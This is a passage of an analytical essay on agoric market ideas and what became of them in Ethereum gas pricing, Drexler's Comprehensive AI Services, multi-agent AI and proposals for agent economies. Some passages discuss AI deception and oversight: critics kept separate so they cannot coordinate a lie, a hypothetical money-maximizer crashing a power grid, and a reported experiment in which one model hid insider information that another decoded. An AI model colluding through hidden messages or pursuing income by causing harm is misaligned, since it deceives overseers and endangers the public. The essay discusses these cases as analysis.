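Ethereum also differs in that its developers, not a market, set the gas charge for each operation. In 2016 attackers slowed the whole network by using operations whose charges were far too low for the work they caused. The developers had to raise those charges, because a fixed list of prices stops waste only where the prices are about right.

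### From bidding to a posted fee

The price of a unit of gas varies. Until August 2021, senders bid a price, and the computer that assembled the next block usually took the highest bids. Each winner paid what it had bid. Drexler and Miller had rejected this first-price rule because it rewards guessing what others will bid. Bids also did not rise while they waited.

A second-price auction would have been hard to run on a blockchain. Whoever assembles a block could add false bids just below the real ones to raise what everyone pays. The 1988 auction depends on an honest auctioneer, which is a reasonable assumption inside one owner's machine but not among strangers.

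In August 2021, EIP-1559 replaced most of the bidding on Ethereum with a *base fee*, a posted price that rises or falls by up to an eighth after each block. Six full blocks in a row roughly double it. Senders state the most they will pay and can add a tip for faster service. Ethereum destroys the base fee instead of paying it to the block's producer, so the producer gains nothing by filling blocks with fake transactions to raise it.

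This is closer to Lange's planning board than to an auction, because a fixed rule posts a price and adjusts it when demand is too high or too low. The rule also works without anyone knowing what a transaction is worth.

In 1988, *Incentive Engineering* predicted that a high price for processor time would attract more processors. High fees on Ethereum cannot increase capacity this way, because each added computer only repeats the work the others already do.

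### Storage that nobody has to keep paying for

Gas works well for processing, which ends when the program stops, but storage continues and Ethereum charges for it only once. Suppose an item costs the network 1 cent a year to keep and its owner paid 10 cents to store it. After ten years the payment no longer covers the cost, and the owner still has no reason to delete the item. Millions of owners add far more data than they delete, so the *state*, meaning all the current balances and contract data, keeps growing. Running a computer that holds all of it becomes harder as a result.

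Ethereum offered a refund for clearing storage. Traders stored junk data when gas was cheap and deleted it when gas was expensive, using the refund to reduce their fees. An upgrade in August 2021 cut the refund sharply.

In 2018 and 2019, Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, and Alexey Akhunov, one of its developers, proposed several plans for charging contracts rent. Under some of them, Ethereum would have evicted a contract that could not pay but kept a short fingerprint of it, so that somebody could restore it later. The plans raised the old question of who pays for a shared object. One contract may hold balances for thousands of people, and its author may have left years ago. A hostile user could also add worthless entries to increase the contract's rent. Programmers had written existing contracts assuming that data would last forever, and they could not easily change them.

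Developers turned to other remedies, such as letting computers check new blocks without holding the whole state, or archiving data that nobody has used for a long time. At the start of 2026, Ethereum still charged no rent for storage.

Solana, a rival blockchain, did at first charge each account regular rent based on its size, and it deleted accounts that ran out of money. Accounts holding enough for two years' rent were exempt. Solana later required every new account to hold this minimum, and then stopped collecting rent altogether. By 2026, "rent" on Solana meant a deposit that the owner got back by closing the account.

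For years, Solana required a deposit of about 0.002 SOL, its currency, on an account for one kind of token. If the owner could have earned 6 percent a year on that money elsewhere, the deposit effectively cost 0.00012 SOL a year. This gives owners some reason to close accounts they don't need, but it can't remove accounts whose owners have forgotten them or lost the password. Eviction in the 1988 proposal was mainly meant to deal with this kind of abandonment. The deposit is also calculated from a fixed rate, not set by bids for scarce space.

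### Which 1988 claims had a test

The best-supported claim is that prices can steer work towards machines with spare capacity. Spawn showed this with programs and Google showed it with teams of engineers, though Google helped by setting the starting prices. There is also good evidence that charges limit waste, since Ethereum's gas fees stop runaway programs even when users are strangers. But Ethereum charges only once for storing data, which its computers must then keep indefinitely, so unused data builds up.

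None of these systems tested the idea that programs would improve through market selection. A Spawn subtask could receive more money if its manager favoured it, but it could not use its earnings to make altered copies of itself. Ethereum's contracts come closer, because they can own money and create other contracts. But people write the new versions, decide which ones to launch and usually keep the profits, so this arrangement is what Miller and Drexler called an indirect market.

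## What did the proposal contribute to Comprehensive AI Services?

In "The marketplace of mind", a section of *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler explained why they hoped markets would speed up work on artificial intelligence. Thirty-one years later, Drexler published a theory called *Comprehensive AI Services* (CAIS), which resembles that section in several ways. CAIS describes advanced AI as a growing set of services for particular tasks, rather than one general-purpose agent.

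### The marketplace of mind

In the 1980s, many AI researchers built expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. Collecting the rules was slow, a problem researchers called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. The AI researcher Mark Stefik had observed that the necessary knowledge was spread across society, and wanted a "knowledge medium" in which many people could combine what they knew. Miller and Drexler thought a market could do this, because it would pay people to contribute.

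Miller and Drexler wanted people to sell services based on their knowledge, rather than the knowledge itself. Suppose a metallurgist has worked out rules for predicting cracks in bridges. If she sells the rules for $1,000, the first buyer can pass them on to everyone else. If she puts them in a program that answers questions for $5 each, she earns the same $1,000, before costs, after 200 questions, and the rules stay private until rivals discover similar ones.

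Miller and Drexler also expected the market as a whole to become intelligent, even if most of the programs in it were simple. Their model was human society. They argued that no individual could match what the computer industry has achieved, though it is only a small part of society. People who think society is stupid often point to committees and crowds, but Miller and Drexler compared this to judging a person's intelligence by their intestines instead of their brain. They also thought it unfair to call society stupid because individuals can do some things that groups can't, just as it would be unfair to call Newton stupid for not speaking Urdu.

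They measured a system's intelligence by the range of goals it can achieve and by how quickly and efficiently it achieves them. The goals can come from outside the system. Someone taking an intelligence test works on problems the tester chose, just as a society works on goals its members choose. A society can therefore be more intelligent than any of its members without having goals of its own.

This definition usefully separates intelligence from will, but it measures only how well a system does what people ask. A system without goals can still do a lot of damage that nobody asked for, as when a fishing industry supplies cheap fish quickly and efficiently while emptying the sea.

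### General ability without a general agent

Drexler used a similar separation in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) to challenge a common picture of advanced AI as a single system that improves itself until it is far more capable than people, then acts in the world to achieve its own goals. Researchers often call such a system an AGI (*artificial general intelligence*) agent. Drexler thought they had too readily assumed that general ability must belong to such an agent.

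In CAIS, a *service* is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Drexler's main example is translation, which may require extensive knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology, but is finished when the text has been translated. After that, the system has no use for more money or computers, or for its own survival.

No fixed list of services could cover everything people might want, so some services develop new ones. If a hospital needs a program to plan its operating rooms, one service might clarify the request, another propose designs, and others train and test the result. For Drexler, general intelligence is this open-ended capacity to develop new abilities, and it doesn't have to belong to a single system.

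Drexler expected the same process to speed up AI research. AI research consists of human tasks, so AI will gradually automate it along with other human tasks. No program needs to rewrite itself for this to happen, because one program can build a better one and remain unchanged. Services that develop services must also be developed, but they can develop one another, so Drexler calls the regress "loopy, not infinite".

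Learning can also happen outside the systems that do the work. If 1,000 self-driving cars each drive for an hour, they collect 1,000 hours of experience. A laboratory can use that experience to train and test a new version, then copy it to every car, so no car has to change its own software while driving.

A client still has to find the right service. Drexler suggests representing both tasks and services as *vectors*, or lists of numbers, and choosing the service whose vector is most similar to the task's. For vectors of length one, a common measure is

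similarity = sum of the products of matching numbers

Suppose, to simplify greatly, that the first number stands for translation and the second for law. A contract that needs translating might be (0.6, 0.8). A general translator at (1, 0) then scores 0.6, while a legal translator at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and gets the job. The online retailer Alibaba already used this kind of matching to recommend products from among billions.

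The score shows which service suits a task, but not which task should come first when the legal translator is busy. The vectors can include requirements, such as a fast answer or a small model. But a client can claim to need a fast answer without giving anything up, which it couldn't do if it had to bid.

### Resemblance and influence

The two proposals compare as follows:

| | 1988 papers | CAIS |
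|---|---|---|
| Basic unit | An object of any size | A service for a particular task |
| Relationship | Client and consultant | Client and service provider |
| Boundaries | Encapsulated information, access and resources | Encapsulation, with limits on information and computing |
| Matching work to providers | Prices, reputations and business agents | Similarity between task and service |
| Source of improvement | Competition for income | Increasingly automated research |
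| Protection against deception | Reputations, bonds and wary buyers | Competing proposals, critics and tests |
| The system as a whole | Intelligent, typically without goals | Intelligent, without a will |

The last row is the closest match. Drexler describes the world economy as a diffuse intelligent system that builds better technology and gathers resources. These tendencies come from many separate activities, not from one agent's plan. He compares treating them as evidence of a superintelligent will to attributing a will to an ecosystem. "The marketplace of mind" makes almost the same argument about society.

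None of this proves that CAIS came from the agoric papers. Drexler cites neither those papers nor anything by Hayek, though this is only weak evidence against influence, because he says in the preface that he made little effort to credit ideas. He thanks Miller, along with dozens of other people, and borrows Chip Morningstar's phrase "the second kind of obvious" for ideas that seem obvious once someone has pointed them out. This shows that he was still in touch with the agoric circle, but not which ideas he took from it.

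Comprehensive AI Services probably had other sources too. Drexler presents encapsulation and the division into clients and servers as ordinary software engineering, which they were by 2019. The idea of intelligence as a society was also familiar in AI. Marvin Minsky, who chaired Drexler's doctoral committee, had used it, and Miller and Drexler cited him in 1988. Most likely, Drexler kept developing ideas he had held for decades, some of which he had first worked out with Miller.

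Drexler records one older origin, an idea he described to Minsky around 1990 for getting trustworthy answers from AI systems that might lie. Minsky encouraged him to write it up, but he put this off for more than 25 years. In the published version, several different systems propose answers and others criticize them. Each system handles a single question, receives only the information it needs, and keeps no memory of earlier questions, so the systems have little chance to coordinate a deception.

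Suppose each of three critics misses a certain fault 30 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it in

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7 percent

of cases. If they are copies of one program with the same blind spot, all three miss it 30 percent of the time. The conserved money of the 1988 papers would not help here, because it cannot expose a false answer that a customer is happy to buy.

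### From prices to engineering

CAIS keeps the division of labour from the 1988 proposal but relies much less on the market. Miller and Drexler wanted prices to coordinate knowledge spread among thousands of programmers. In CAIS's self-driving example, a central laboratory gathers the knowledge and sends the same software back to every car. Drexler considered automated research compatible with either centralized or decentralized development, so CAIS doesn't depend on Hayek's argument for markets.

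Costs have a different purpose in CAIS too. Drexler suggests charging a system for computing while developers are training it, so that it doesn't acquire abilities its task doesn't need. A simple version is

score = quality of work − weight × computing used

Suppose two translation systems both have a quality of 90. One uses 2 units of computing, and the other, which can also plan road journeys, uses 5. With a weight of 4 points subtracted per unit, they score 82 and 70, so training favours the one that only translates. Developers can set the weight higher than the real cost of computing to keep a system narrow. In an agoric system, overpricing computing in this way would be a mistake, because programs would waste other resources to save computing.

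The method removes only abilities that don't improve the results enough to justify the resources they use, so a translator keeps its knowledge of chemistry if that improves its translations enough. Drexler wanted translators to have broad knowledge and argued that a limited task would keep them safe. But if many tasks need the same broad knowledge, one large system may be cheaper than many separate ones, which weakens the case for specialized services.

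The biggest change since 1988 concerns programs that earn money for themselves, as they would in a direct market. In 2019, Drexler named "money-maximizers" among the most difficult dangers. He imagined a learning system with internet access and the goal of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. Such a system might bet that a company's shares will fall, then crash a power grid to make them fall.

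Encapsulation can prevent theft inside a computer, but it does not protect things outside it, such as power grids or newspapers. A market that selects programs for their income would also favour those that stay in business and gain resources, tendencies that CAIS is meant to keep out of AI systems. The two proposals are therefore compatible only if services charge for their work without evolving to pursue income.

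### Would one agent outperform many services?

Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, made a well-known case against relying on such services in his 2016 essay "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs". He argued that agents have an economic advantage, since a program that only recommends share trades must wait for a person to approve each one, while a rival's agent can trade immediately. He also argued that agents learn better, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use their computing time.

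Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed CAIS with Drexler several times, was also sceptical of many of its conclusions, but he called the ideas important in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019).

Drexler accepted that people would want agents, and counted them among the services AI could provide. He also expected AI to take over fast tactical decisions, such as steering a car. He thought leaders would prefer to make slower strategic decisions themselves, choosing among plans AI systems had drawn up, because giving up their authority would gain them little.

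He also denied that putting every ability inside one agent makes it easier to build. Developers would still have to solve the same problems, and they could no longer test and replace the parts separately. Drexler uses "comprehensive" to mean "general", so by definition no agent can offer a service outside CAIS. But this doesn't answer Branwen's main point, that the agent may do the same work faster or at lower cost.

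Another worry is that a collection of services might behave like one dangerous agent. Drexler replied that separate systems can compete and criticize one another, and that a client can use one to check another's work. A program that doesn't change between tasks also can't adapt to another program's plans. But he conceded that harmful interactions between services would probably be routine, that no clear line separates agents from other systems, and that researchers needed to study how agent-like behaviour could arise by accident.

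The most serious doubt is whether limited tasks keep goals limited. Minsky had pointed out to Drexler that even a narrow goal can justify enormous plans. A machine whose goal is to play the best possible game of chess could use every computer on Earth. Drexler's answer is to limit the time and resources for a task as well as its subject. A machine told to "suggest a good move within ten seconds, on this computer" has no reason to acquire another computer.

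This works if clients want limited tasks done. Many would pay more for an unsupervised system that earns money for them indefinitely, and Drexler thought people might well build one. He hoped that by then other AI services would be strong enough to contain it, which is reasonable but depends on those defensive services being built first and on people using them.

### Drexler's later revisions

By 2023, language models had shown much broader abilities than Drexler had expected from single systems. The technology had turned out very differently than he had imagined, but he still thought his general account fitted the facts quite well. In "The Open Agency Model", published that year, he put more emphasis on separate roles than on narrow abilities.

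*Agency* here means something like a government agency, an organization that acts through many people with different jobs. Suppose a city wants to reduce flooding. Some AI models propose plans, others look for faults in them, and officials choose one. Other systems then carry out the plan in limited steps, and still others check the results. One general model can fill several of these roles, so this version does not depend on the failed forecast about narrow components. But if the planner and its critics are copies of the same model, their mistakes are less likely to be independent.

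In a 2025 essay, "Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything", Drexler argued that people expect AI to want survival and power because every other intelligence they know evolved by natural selection. Developers instead select AI systems for useful work, which is a good reason not to assume that AI has animal drives. This argument would be less reassuring in a direct market, where a program that didn't cover its costs would disappear.

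### The forecast and present AI

The forecast was right about how companies would supply AI. They train a model centrally, release it as a fixed version, and charge customers to use copies of it over the internet. A copy starts when a customer needs it and stops when the work is done.

AI also speeds up AI research in roughly the way Drexler expected. In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to programs, automatic tests score the results, and the best programs become the starting point for further changes. It found a way to speed up one part of the training of Gemini, Google's language model, which cut total training time by 1 percent. AlphaEvolve was one tool in a process that people directed, and it did not rewrite itself.

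The forecast was much less accurate about specialization. Drexler doubted that one system could usefully learn the whole range of human knowledge, and found it "difficult to imagine" what that would mean. By 2025, leading language models could translate, write software, interpret pictures and answer questions about law. Companies still build specialized systems for tasks such as predicting protein shapes, but general models have replaced many of the separate services he had in mind.

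Drexler had pointed to *mixture-of-experts* models, which divide their calculations among many small networks. Several leading models now use this design, but the networks seldom correspond to jobs that people would recognize. In the translation system he cited, the networks specialized in peculiar details of grammar and meaning, so developers could not take out a "law expert" and test it separately. The design reduces computation but doesn't provide the separate, testable parts that were supposed to make CAIS safer.

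Models also overcame the knowledge bottleneck without the market that Miller and Drexler had proposed. Developers trained them on enormous amounts of existing text, and most of its authors earn nothing when a model uses what it learned from them. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. This one-time payment doesn't depend on how often anyone benefits from a book. Charge-per-use now pays the companies that run the models much more than the people whose knowledge went into them.

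### One model directing others

Teams of AI agents look more like CAIS. "How we built our multi-agent research system" (Anthropic, 2025) describes a lead model that divides a question among several *subagents*, which search for information at the same time and report back. If someone asks for the board members of every large technology company, each subagent can look up a few of the companies.

On Anthropic's own research test, the team did 90.2 percent better than a single copy of the lead model. This supports Drexler's claim that dividing work has advantages even when the workers are very capable. But the team used about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat. On another test, the amount of text processed explained 80 percent of the variation in models' results, so processing more text probably accounted for much of the team's gain. Anthropic also found such teams less suitable for most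 programming, where the parts of a task depend more on one another.

The subagents don't bid for work, own anything or choose their customers. Early versions of the lead model sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question. Anthropic corrected this with written instructions to use one agent for a simple fact, two to four for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research. Miller and Drexler had wanted prices to replace fixed rules like these, since the right number of agents also depends on how busy the machines are and how much the answer is worth.

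Prices do affect how developers build such systems. Suppose a cheap model charges 1 cent per question and answers 80 percent of them correctly, while an expensive one charges 10 cents. If a developer can detect wrong answers at no cost and sends only those to the expensive model, the average cost is

1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 cents

instead of 10. The developer responds to prices, but the two models don't. Miller and Drexler expected the same of medium-sized objects, which would keep accounts but not bargain.

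Something closer to a price appears inside the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. Most of its layers have 256 specialized networks, and each small piece of text goes to the eight with the highest scores. Without some correction, a few popular networks could get most of the work. During training, the system therefore lowers an adjustment for each overloaded network and raises it for each underused one:

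routing score = suitability + adjustment

If two networks compete for the last place with suitabilities of 0.70 and 0.66, the first gets the work. If the first is overloaded and its adjustment falls to −0.05, its score drops to 0.65 and the work goes to the second. The adjustment has the same effect as a price that rises with demand, and it is set by a fixed rule, like the prices on Lange's planning board. But no network pays this price or earns anything from it, and the adjustments stop changing before training ends, so they can't respond to what customers need later.

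## Would a decentralized market order serve people once AI systems trade in it?

Drexler's account of AI services gave markets only a minor role, but Miller kept them at the centre. With Allison Duettmann and Christine Peterson, he wrote a book that applies the 1988 ideas to a whole society of people and AI systems. Miller and Peterson are senior fellows of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that Peterson and Drexler helped found. In *Gaming the Future*, Duettmann (2024) presents a simplified edition of the book and relates it to d/acc, a movement inspired by Buterin that favours defensive and decentralized technology.

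### A superintelligence that already exists

Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, the chapter on AI, argues that civilization is already a superintelligence because it combines the knowledge of many people and institutions to solve problems none could solve alone. It also argues that civilization largely serves human interests, because people mostly deal with one another by consent, and both sides of a voluntary exchange expect to be better off by their own standards. Nobody has to decide which goals are right. Foresight Institute's *OVERVIEW* describes the aim as rapidly increasing intelligence "serving a diversity of goals".

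AI systems would join this civilization as new participants. It would be built on secure computing modeled on seL4, a small operating-system core that enforces a few simple rules and leaves everything else to specialized programs that send one another requests. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson would also divide power as the US Constitution does, by giving each office only the powers its job requires and having institutions check one another. They fear the alternative of a single AI system controlling the world, because rivals might start a war to prevent it and, once it was in control, everyone would depend on its goals.

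Much of this comes from the 1988 papers. "The marketplace of mind" had already described society as an intelligent system that needs no goals of its own. In those papers, encapsulation made exchange between programs voluntary, and prices let programs use one another's local knowledge. The book adds Drexler's later picture of AI as a growing set of services.

Its boldest claim is that if AI systems can get what they want only through voluntary cooperation, "we need not worry about their goal structure". A system that always wants more resources would then have to please others to get them, as a greedy shopkeeper has to please customers. The claim holds only if AI systems cannot use force or fraud anywhere, including outside computers. The three also warn that voluntary cooperation could break down if one participant grew nearly as large as the rest of the world.

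### "Participants are not people"

In *Comparative Ecology*, Miller and Drexler listed several ways in which a market of programs would be simpler than a human one. Most of them disappear when AI systems and people trade in the same economy:

| In the 1988 software market | In a shared economy |
|---|---|
| Participants "are not people", so bankruptcy doesn't hurt them | People can go broke too |
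| Encapsulation prevents force absolutely | Police and courts prevent it imperfectly |
| Basic resources cause nothing like pollution | Data centres use land, water and electricity |
| Only information services are for sale | People also need food and housing |

Miller and Drexler also noted that a market in which programs own resources would evolve more like "social darwinism" than human societies do. They quoted the philosopher Karl Popper's remark that people let their theories die in their stead. A shopkeeper, for example, can drop a bad method of managing stock and stay in business, but a program in this kind of market disappears along with its bad method.

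They did expect people to take part by putting money into the market and buying its services, but people would be "in no sense protected" from its pressures. This was hardly alarming in 1988, because people could earn money in the rest of the economy, where programs were not competing for their jobs.

### A thousand times as much to share

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2024) offers a reason to hope that powerful rivals would accept a peaceful order. He argues that the prospect of far greater resources can reduce greed and conflict, even though dividing them is still a zero-sum game. He made the same argument at a London conference in 2018.

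Suppose two equal rivals expect their combined resources to grow. They can share the total equally, or one can try to take 90 percent. Drexler measures value on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts the same. The value of an outcome to one rival is then the natural logarithm of how many times richer it becomes:

| Total resources grow | Value of half | Value of 90 percent | Chance of success that makes grabbing worthwhile |
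|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.41 | 0.99 | 41% |
| 1,000 times | 6.91 | 7.50 | 92% |

The last column assumes that a failed attempt leaves the rival no richer than before. A gamble at even odds is worth taking if growth is modest, but with thousandfold growth the rival would be risking a near-certain fortune for a small improvement. If a failed attempt led to a destructive war, the required chance of success would be higher still.

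This result depends on how much the rival stands to lose, which differs between the two rows. The logarithm alone doesn't produce it, since a 90 percent share is worth 0.59 more than half in both. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler adds a psychological point that the formula leaves out: someone who lives on $100,000 a year would care much more about doubling that than about getting $200 million instead of $100 million. He concedes that some people want power over others, which growth cannot satisfy, and that any such future would be deeply disruptive.

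Drexler's argument is persuasive for rivals who can hurt each other. But a person who can't threaten anyone gets a share only if somebody chooses to give it, and the argument offers no reason to do so, even though giving would cost little. If the economy were 1,000 times larger, a thousandth of it would equal everything people have today.

### People with little to sell

Duettmann, Miller and Peterson accept that AI systems may eventually do everything better than people, but they point to *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

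Suppose a machine can produce either 100 designs or 100 translations in an hour, and a person can produce one design or four translations. A translation takes the machine as long as a design, but takes the person only a quarter as long. If they trade at two translations per design, the person can get two designs for an hour's work instead of one, and the machine can get two translations in the time it would take to make one.

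But if anyone can rent another such machine for 50 cents an hour, a translation costs half a cent, and the person's four translations sell for 2 cents. The person still gains from trade, since 2 cents now buys four designs, but it isn't enough to buy a meal. Comparative advantage guarantees that a person can gain something from trade, not that they will earn enough to live on.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues build a much broader warning on this problem. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well mainly because they depend on people to function. About 60 percent of US national income pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of the economy. Shops sell people coffee because people have money, and most people have money because they can do useful work. If AI replaces that work, people's income and their influence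 over what the economy produces could shrink, even if no AI system breaks a rule or seizes power.

In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*, people grow richer but control a falling share of the economy. Suppose people direct $100 of spending and AI systems direct $1. If human spending grows by 3 percent a year and AI spending by 30 percent, then after 20 years people direct about $181 and AI systems about $190. People are 80 percent richer, but most of the economy now produces what AI systems choose to buy.

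In the severe version, *absolute disempowerment*, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities. Rising wages would be poor evidence that workers were safe, because demand for people to do the tasks machines couldn't yet do might raise wages for years before they collapsed.

The case for voluntary exchange has a gap, because every trade can be voluntary and still leave some people worse off when they are outbid for something they need. For example, when a landowner sells a farm to a data-centre company, both gain, but the tenant who grew food there was not a party to the sale.

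According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), scenarios of this kind assume that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose influence. Voters might instead restrict AI while governments still need them. Kulveit and colleagues, however, argue that companies profiting from AI would use their money to influence both governments and public opinion. That prediction about politics is much less certain than the arithmetic of wages.

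### Owners, rivals and property rights

The simplest reply is that people can own the AI systems. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses companies run by AI systems but owned by people. It points out that someone must receive the returns from automation, and that a human owner has little reason to let an AI system spend the company's money on its own aims. Human ownership would keep wealth with people, but it would also mean giving up the direct market proposed in 1988, in which programs would keep their earnings and use them to grow.

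Ownership protects only owners, though, and many people have little except their ability to work. To support them, a government would have to tax the machines and share out the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would leave citizens dependent on payments from a state that no longer needs their work, because it lives on taxes from AI companies.

Oil states offer some evidence. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) cites Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela as countries whose governments neglect their people because they don't need their labour, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries. They better illustrate relative disempowerment, since many of their citizens live comfortably but have little say. The paper still gives sensible advice that governments should tax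 AI use before they lose their reasons to share the money. Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil, has shared the proceeds widely.

Another defence relies on rivalry among AI systems. If none is very large, each has an interest in stopping any other from taking over, and people benefit from the balance. But rivals protect others only when it serves their own interests. Competition among meat companies, for example, has done little for chickens. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson blame the mistreatment of animals on the lack of any voluntary framework between species, and hope that people can set up boundaries with AI systems in time. Unlike chickens, people can at least negotiate boundaries, but somebody must also enforce them.

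AI systems might also cooperate with one another more easily than with people. If two programs can read each other's code, each can check in advance whether the other will keep a promise, a kind of proof that people can't offer. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson see a danger that AI systems will "out-cooperate" people. They describe an experiment in which an AI model concealed insider information about Microsoft in a remark about clouds on the horizon. People found the remark cryptic, but another AI model decoded it and changed its investment advice.

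Secure property is the defence closest to the 1988 papers, and it is strong inside a computer. An AI system can't take money from a well-designed account just because it is intelligent. But no program enforces the ownership of a house. Courts and police do that, and the worry about governments that no longer need their citizens applies to both.

A better argument for spreading wealth and power widely comes from Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, which considers things that many people want for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries. Suppose each of 1,000 people values a dollar spent on reducing that poverty at 1 cent, and a dollar spent on themselves at a full dollar. None of them would give alone, but if they all agree to give $1, each gets $10 worth of what they value. Forethought tentatively concludes that wide distribution of power offers more gains of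 this kind, but only if people can coordinate. A market doesn't provide that coordination by itself, which is the public-goods problem that *Comparative Ecology* left unsolved.

### If the programs have interests

Miller and Drexler accepted bankruptcy in software because it hurt nobody. But if some AI systems turn out to have experiences or interests that matter morally, a direct market could treat them very badly.

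AI programs can copy themselves, which could drive down what both they and people earn. Suppose customers spend 100 credits a day on a service, and each copy of the program that provides it costs 1 credit a day to run. Making another copy is profitable as long as each earns more than 1 credit a day, so copying continues until about 100 copies share the work and each earns barely enough to keep running. A small fall in demand would then shut some of them down. The same competition would hold down the price of any human work the copies could do.

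*AI Agent Economics* (2026) puts language models in a mild version of this position. Each simulated world contains six identical agents and lasts 25 days. An agent starts with 38 units of energy, uses 3 a day to stay active and 0.08 each time it calls its model, and earns energy by solving cybersecurity problems. The experiment was designed to test whether agents would trade with one another and help those running out of energy. The three problems set each day were worth 70 units in total, and six agents needed only 18 to stay active, so agents could spare energy to help others. Helping would be harder if there weren't enough for everyone.

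Peter Salib, a legal scholar, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argue in "AI Rights for Human Safety" that letting AI systems own property and enforce contracts would make people safer, because the systems would have more to gain from trade than from conflict. Their argument applies the reasoning of *Gaming the Future* to legal rights and has the same weakness, since it depends on AI systems continuing to find something worth buying from people.

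Granting that AI systems have interests would also change what counts as a good outcome. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a "successor view", on which consumption by AI agents counts as welfare. In a simple version,

welfare = human consumption + λ × consumption by AI agents

If a change takes 10 units of welfare from people and gives agents 12, total welfare falls by 10 when λ, the weight on agents' welfare, is 0 and rises by 2 when λ is 1. The paper warns of a "Hollow Economy", in which measured activity explodes while human control disappears. Someone who sets λ at 1 could see progress in some of the same figures. A market can't determine λ, because prices reflect what participants will pay and not whose consumption matters.

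### Agent markets with controlled borders

In the Google DeepMind paper *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose a middle course between an open market and a ban. They expect AI agents to trade with one another faster than people can supervise. They call the resulting set of markets a *sandbox economy*. Its most important feature is *permeability*, the degree to which events inside it can affect the human economy and vice versa.

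A market completely sealed off from the rest of the economy would be useless to anyone outside it, but accidents in a completely open one could spread. In the "flash crash" of 2010, for example, automated trading programs contributed to a sudden collapse in US share prices. Tomašev and colleagues think that a large and very open agent economy will arise unless people deliberately plan otherwise. They would prefer to design how it connects to the human economy. Agents might use their own currency, for example, with limits on exchanging it for ordinary money. Automated monitors would freeze suspicious transactions, and people would review only the hardest cases.

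They also suggest a way to include people who have nothing to sell. Every user would get the same amount of agent currency, and their agents would bid for shared resources such as computing time. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who proposed an *envy test* for fairness. Suppose Ana and Ben start with 100 credits each. Ana's agent pays 70 for an hour on a fast machine, and Ben's pays 40 for access to a database. The result passes the test if Ana wouldn't swap her hour and 30 remaining credits for Ben's access and 60 credits, and Ben wouldn't swap either.

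Users might have to prove that they are distinct humans, so that one person can't collect many allowances. Miller and Drexler rejected voting by programs for a similar reason.

People with equal budgets can still end up with unequal purchases if one has an agent that negotiates better. Suppose Ana and Ben each have 100 credits. If Ana's agent pays 8 credits for what Ben's agent buys for 10, Ana can buy 25 percent more than Ben. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals, and they worry that rich users will buy better agents and use them to become richer.

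A deeper problem is whether people can exchange agent currency for dollars. If they can buy it with dollars, the rich can add to their equal allowance. If they can't sell it for dollars, someone who has lost a job can't use it to pay rent. Allowing people to sell it but not buy it would solve both problems, but someone outside the agent economy would have to supply the dollars, which brings back the question of taxes. Tomašev and colleagues recommend a stronger social safety net alongside their markets, so they don't claim that equal allowances are enough.

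The proposal by Tomašev and colleagues resembles the agoric papers in many ways. Agents bid for computing, build reputations and pass payment back along a chain to everyone who contributed to a result. But Tomašev and colleagues don't cite Miller and Drexler or Hayek, and they write that markets have received little attention as a way to coordinate advanced AI agents. Their closest citation is *Market-Based Control*, the 1996 book in which Miller, Hardy, Tribble and two colleagues published their auction for network capacity. The similarity probably comes from a shared background in economics and distributed computing rather than direct influence.

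Miller and Drexler wanted to find out what a market would do with very few rules, whereas the DeepMind group wants to steer one. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues go further and present controlled markets as a safety measure. They argue that general intelligence may first appear in a group of cooperating agents, none of which has it alone, so testing each agent separately would miss it. "The marketplace of mind" predicted something close to this in 1988, but treated it as something to hope for.

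### The first agent economies

Companies have begun to build the open version. *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* (2026), a survey that cites the DeepMind proposal, lists payment systems for AI agents from Coinbase, Google, and Stripe with its partner Tempo. Researchers are also starting to measure agent economies in actual use, as in *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy* (2026), but most experiments are still simulations.

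The most relevant study tests what happens to people's incomes when AI agents set prices and wages. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 language-model agents in charge of a simulated town based on the lakeside district of Pokhara in Nepal. The agents earned wages, ran businesses and set prices for up to 26 simulated weeks. No agent could create money, a condition set out in the 1988 papers.

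When the number of tourists rose twelvefold, business revenue rose 4.62-fold. About 1.5 times as many businesses made sales, and each took in about three times as much. In a working market, busy owners would raise prices and compete for staff. Here wages rose only 3 percent, which could have been chance, and the agents changed the prices of 0.3 percent of 3,981 menu items. The ranking from richest to poorest hardly changed over two simulated weeks.

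Regmi and colleagues do not show that AI agents will always behave like this, and different instructions might make them adjust prices more often. But in this town the tourists' money went almost no further than business owners, even though every sale was voluntary, the money was secure and no single agent was in control.
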